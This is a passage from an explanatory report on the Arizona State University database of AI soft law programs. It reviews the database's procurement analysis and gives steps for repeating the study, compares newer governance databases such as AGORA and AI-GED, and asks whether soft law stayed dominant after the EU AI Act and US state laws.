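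The percentages for purposes add up to 140% because a statement could have up to two purposes. If every statement had at least one, then 35 of the 86 had two. In the category of improving processes, the British government and the World Economic Forum advised public agencies to keep testing an AI tool throughout its life and to require open licensing so that they don't depend on one vendor. A New York City task force's call for best practices in procurement and other areas is an example of creating soft law. The Council of Europe urged countries to use procurement to promote equal access to human rights. The category of speeding up technology includes industrial policy, such as France's statement that its procurement should "support European industries".

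Gutierrez concluded that government is the main participant in these discussions and their main target. Governments issued 48% of the statements alone and 40% jointly with others. The conclusion is reasonable, since governments buy on a large scale and publish rules about it. But searching for "procurement" exaggerates government's role, because that is the usual word in government, whereas a company may write about purchasing, sourcing or choosing vendors. None of the internal statements came from programs led by companies. Companies may have given their own buyers no guidance on AI, or they may have used other words or kept the guidance private.

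A search for "procurement" also misses "procure", as well as any program with instructions for agencies on what to put in a tender or contract that doesn't use the term. It can miss translated programs too, because Google Translate may have turned a ministry's word for procurement into "purchasing" or "contracting".

The 44 programs are only 7% of the database and all use a particular word, so the percentages don't describe AI soft law in general. The other 93% may also contain advice on buying AI. A few of the 44 could supply many of the statements, especially a guide written entirely about procurement. The 44 programs were released in 2018 on average, which Gutierrez found interesting, but almost any subject would give a similar average because most of the database is from 2017 to 2019.

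### How to repeat the study on another subject

The procurement spreadsheet is a good model because Gutierrez and Marchant put the codebook, the passages and the classification of each statement on separate sheets, where others can check them. A reader who wanted to study the programs' text on children, for example, could take the following steps.

1. Look in the codebook for a theme or sub-theme on the subject. If there is one, start with the excerpts that have that label, then search the full text for passages the coders missed.
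2. List the words an issuer might use, including different forms and likely translations: "child", "children", "minor", "pupil", "teenager", "under 18".
3. Test the list on programs that are known to cover the subject. In 2019, Marchant listed an IEEE project for a standard on child and student data. If the database includes it, the search should find it.
4. Read every result in context and discard the irrelevant ones, such as "a minor change". Decide where one statement ends and the next begins, and write the rule down.
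5. Define each category with an example before coding, and state whether a statement can have more than one. Ask a second person to code a sample independently, and report how often the two agree.
6. Count programs as well as statements, and show how many statements come from the longest few documents.
7. Compare the results with the whole database before calling anything unusual. If governments issued half of the statements on children, that means little until it is set against their share of all programs.
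8. Publish the search terms and the coded statements, and give the database's cut-off date next to the main result.

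## Who else has used the database, and when a newer source serves better

Outside authors mostly cite the database for its size, mentioning the 634 programs in arguments that don't depend on what the programs contain. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a reanalysis of the coded data, so the project's figures still lack an independent check.

### What outside authors take from it

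A typical case is a December 2021 article by Craig Shank in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, which cites the "comprehensive study of 634 AI soft law programs" alongside three smaller collections. Shank cites only the smaller collections for his claim that AI soft law converges on subjects such as transparency, fairness and safety. He mainly argues that soft law needs requirements specific enough to check, for example through certification. Shank took part in the Arizona workshop, and Gutierrez and colleagues selected the articles in that issue from the Koch-funded project, so he is not an entirely outside user.

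The same is true of *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, which Shank co-wrote and Marchant advised on. It cites "600+" programs to illustrate the claim that soft law is more plentiful than hard law and has grown faster. The number can't support that comparison, because the database contains no hard law.

Hadfield and Clark use more of the database's findings in the 2026 journal version of their article: the total number of programs, the definition of soft law, the shares for recent programs and for standards, and its authors' forecast that soft law would dominate AI governance. They also cite the full report's finding that about half of the standards concern autonomous vehicles, so the 60 standards are a poor guide to how standards bodies treated AI in general.

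Two later databases did not use it. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) names several earlier collections and cites a separate paper by Gutierrez on incentives, but does not mention the Arizona database. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) lists eight sources for its own database, including the review by Jobin and colleagues but not the Arizona database. Timing may be part of the reason, since the Arizona team released its data in 2021, and Hadfield and Clark date the turn from voluntary principles towards formal regulation to about 2020.

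### Updates, the second grant and access

There is no sign that the team extended the database past 2019. Arizona State University's record of the second Koch grant, for 2023 and 2024, marks the project as finished and lists no dataset or publication.

Marchant kept collecting documents, and in 2024 he and Benjamin Faveri produced their dataset of AI standards and another of more than 200 US laws and regulations on AI. Both date from the period of the second grant, but nothing in the grant record connects them to that grant. They are also separate collections, so adding them to the 634 programs would not update the database.

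The Brookings launch article links to the data, and Marchant described the database as publicly available in his article for the Carnegie Council. If the link no longer works, the written report is easier to find than the data. Hadfield and Clark give an address for the report at the university's law school and an Internet Archive copy from June 2025. The report is also on SSRN, a repository for academic papers. The procurement spreadsheet includes the codebook but only the passages on procurement. Anyone who obtains the full file can help others repeat the count by keeping a copy and publishing it with their results, if the licence permits.

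### How the newer databases compare

The largest alternative is AGORA, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, publishes the AI Governance Ecosystem Database (AI-GED). The University of the Andes in Bogotá has a repository of guidelines for the public sector, which the project Systems of Public Algorithms (2025) launched in December 2025. The OECD maintains a repository of national AI policies.

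| Database | What it covers | Size | How it classifies entries | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University | Soft law from all sectors, worldwide | 634 programs | Up to 107 variables and themes | Stops at 2019 |
| AGORA | Laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, mostly American | Over 1,000 documents | 77 labels; a second person reviews the first's work | Frequent; version 1.30.0 appeared in June 2026 |
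| AI-GED | Laws, strategies, government programs and voluntary commitments, worldwide | 734 initiatives | Type, issuer, audience and five groups of principles | Data to the end of 2024 |
| University of the Andes | Rules and guidance for public bodies | 113 instruments | Twelve search filters, including branch of government | First version, November 2025 |
| OECD | Government AI policies | Over 800 initiatives in January 2025 | Type of policy instrument | Continuous |

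AGORA has the best-documented coding. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators and compared the results for all 77 labels. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Scores for individual labels ranged from 0.43 to 1, so a researcher should check a label's score before relying on it. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, a language model now drafts the summaries, but people still assign the labels.

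According to the same documentation, AGORA aims to include all US federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, and all executive orders since then. Staff collect state and foreign documents as they come across them. AGORA's coverage starts just after the Arizona database stops, but joining the two into one timeline would be misleading. Most of the dramatic move from soft law to hard law that it would show around 2020 would come from switching from a worldwide collection of soft law to an American collection that is mainly law.

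AGORA's total includes many bills that never passed, and its staff divide large statutes, such as the annual US defence act, into several documents. Anyone counting laws in force needs to filter by status and then recombine the divided statutes.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have used language models to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents by risk, industry and other subjects. Their pilot, which CSET describes in *Mapping the AI governance landscape*, compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the models tend to mark a subject as covered when a document only contains language about governance. An older version of the map told readers to disregard the result for one risk, "governance failure", because the model had misinterpreted the term. The models' scores are useful for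 finding documents to read, but an exact percentage based on them needs checking by hand.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), by other researchers, uses the scores to study which industries federal documents cover. To count as good coverage, a document must address the subject clearly and specifically in at least several sentences. The Arizona team's 43% figure for transparency is based on a less strict test, which is whether a label appears at all.

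AI-GED is closest in scope to the Arizona database, but it does not replace it for the earlier years. Its yearly figures add up to 319 initiatives from 2011 to 2019, about half of what the Arizona team found by the same cut-off. It is more useful for the 415 initiatives from 2020 to 2024 and for the spread of AI policy beyond rich countries. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, went from three initiatives in 2015–2019 to 12 in 2020–2024.

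National and local government bodies issued 68% of the initiatives in AI-GED, compared with the 36% that governments issued alone in the Arizona database. The Igarapé Institute took 47% of AI-GED's entries from the OECD repository, which leaves out companies and civil society. It acknowledges that this may bias the result, so the higher share doesn't show that governments have become the main issuers. AI-GED's published tables also need checking, because one lists only three initiatives for upper-middle-income countries, although China, which is in that group, has 27. The labels for upper-middle-income and low-income countries have probably been swapped.

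The Andes repository is much smaller and more specialised. Of its 113 instruments, 94 date from 2023 to 2025, so it overlaps very little with the Arizona database. It covers how public bodies develop, buy, use and evaluate AI, so it is a good source for updating the procurement study. Readers could easily confuse its co-creator, Juan David Gutiérrez, with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez if a citation gives only the surname.

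The OECD repository is better for recent national policies. The Igarapé Institute notes that the OECD's data lists parts of the same policy in separate rows, so counting rows would overstate the number of policies.

Language is still a problem. AGORA consists mainly of English documents, and the Igarapé Institute's published search phrases are also in English. The Andes repository is in Spanish and English, which probably helps explain why it found 16 instruments in Argentina, more than in any other country except the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has the most careful translation procedure. Its coding scheme marks which records came from translated text and whether they passed a round-trip check, which normally means translating the text back and comparing it with the original. Two researchers must also validate any record for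 which the AI's confidence was low.

### Choosing a source for a research question

Readers researching technical standards need a more specialised collection, such as the Faveri and Marchant dataset or the AI Standards Exchange Database, which is run by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) describes a survey, available on request, of existing standards and the gaps between them.

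For company policies on generative AI, *IGGA* (2025) lists about 160 documents from industry. Some are not policies, such as a news item about Domino's Pizza working with Microsoft and another about a new LegalZoom product. A researcher should therefore read each entry before counting it as soft law.

| Research question | Best starting point |
|---|---|
| What soft law on AI existed before 2020, and who issued it? | The Arizona database |
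| What did early programs contain on a particular subject? | The Arizona database's labelled excerpts |
| What has the US federal government proposed or enacted since 2020? | AGORA, filtered by status |
| Which risks and industries do American documents discuss? | MIT's classification of AGORA, with a sample checked by hand |
| How has AI policy spread through Africa, Asia and Latin America? | AI-GED, then the OECD repository for recent years |
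| What rules do public bodies follow when they buy or use AI? | The Andes repository |
| What technical standards exist for AI? | Faveri and Marchant, or the AI Standards Exchange Database |
| What have companies published on generative AI? | *IGGA*, after removing news and product announcements |
| How do hard and soft law compare within one country? | The middle-power study, if the country is one of its 20 |

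None of the newer collections covers post-2019 soft law from companies, non-profits and governments worldwide with labels as detailed as Arizona's. A researcher who needs that would have to combine several sources, remove the duplicates and recode the documents under one scheme.

### Did soft law remain dominant?

On the cover sheet of the procurement spreadsheet, Gutierrez and Marchant predicted that soft law would be "the dominant form of artificial intelligence (AI) governance for the foreseeable future", because it has no geographic boundaries and any organisation can write, amend or adopt it. That is a good reason to expect a lot of soft law, but a weaker one to expect it to have more effect on what companies do, since they are also free to ignore it.

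Johnson and Bowman (2021), writing in the same issue of the magazine as Shank's article, similarly expected global AI governance to consist mainly of softer measures in the short to medium term. They allowed for an exception if a conflict involving autonomous weapons pushed military AI up the political agenda. Their forecast is easier to test because it has a rough time limit and a stated exception.

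If "dominant" means most numerous, the Arizona authors were right at least until the end of 2024. Laws and binding agreements account for 24 of the 734 initiatives in AI-GED, or about 3%. (The Igarapé Institute gives 4%, apparently by adding two rounded figures.) Most of the 24 were still proposals in January 2025. Recommendations, government programs and voluntary commitments make up 80% of the total. Binding instruments are more common inside government, however, and make up 52% of the Andes repository.

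A count of documents gives the EU AI Act the same weight as one company's page of principles. The Act, adopted in 2024, applies to AI systems sold or used in the EU wherever the provider is based, and its fines can depend on a company's worldwide revenue. The Igarapé Institute estimated that the three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, those of the EU, China and Peru, applied to about 23% of the world's population.

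California also has binding rules. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Soft law is probably no longer the dominant form of governance for the companies covered by these laws.

US federal policy fits the forecast better, though it has changed direction more than once. Hadfield and Clark describe how Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) required developers to notify the government when they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) relies on a voluntary review framework. A company that sells the same model in San Francisco and Paris can therefore face a voluntary federal process as well as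 binding state and European laws.

The two kinds of law also depend on each other. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows certain technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Until those standards exist, it can use a code of practice instead. The code for general-purpose models came out in 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the obligations behind the code apply whether or not a company signs. Soft law also influences policy. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British international law institute BIICL, notes that more than 40 countries have endorsed the OECD AI Principles and that national strategies cite them.

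Soft law may have a gap to fill even after a law has passed. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, companies selling such systems will have to rely more on voluntary standards and older laws not written for AI.

The Arizona database can't show whether the forecast was right. It stops before the period the forecast covers, and it has no hard law to compare with the soft law. Adding programs from 2020 onwards would fix only the first problem. A fair test would follow the same countries over several years, record both their hard and soft law, and find out which kind of law led companies to change how they built or sold AI. The middle-power study records some of this law for 20 jurisdictions. Finding out why companies made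 changes would need evidence from inside them, such as interviews, audit results or dated internal policies that can be matched to a new law or code.
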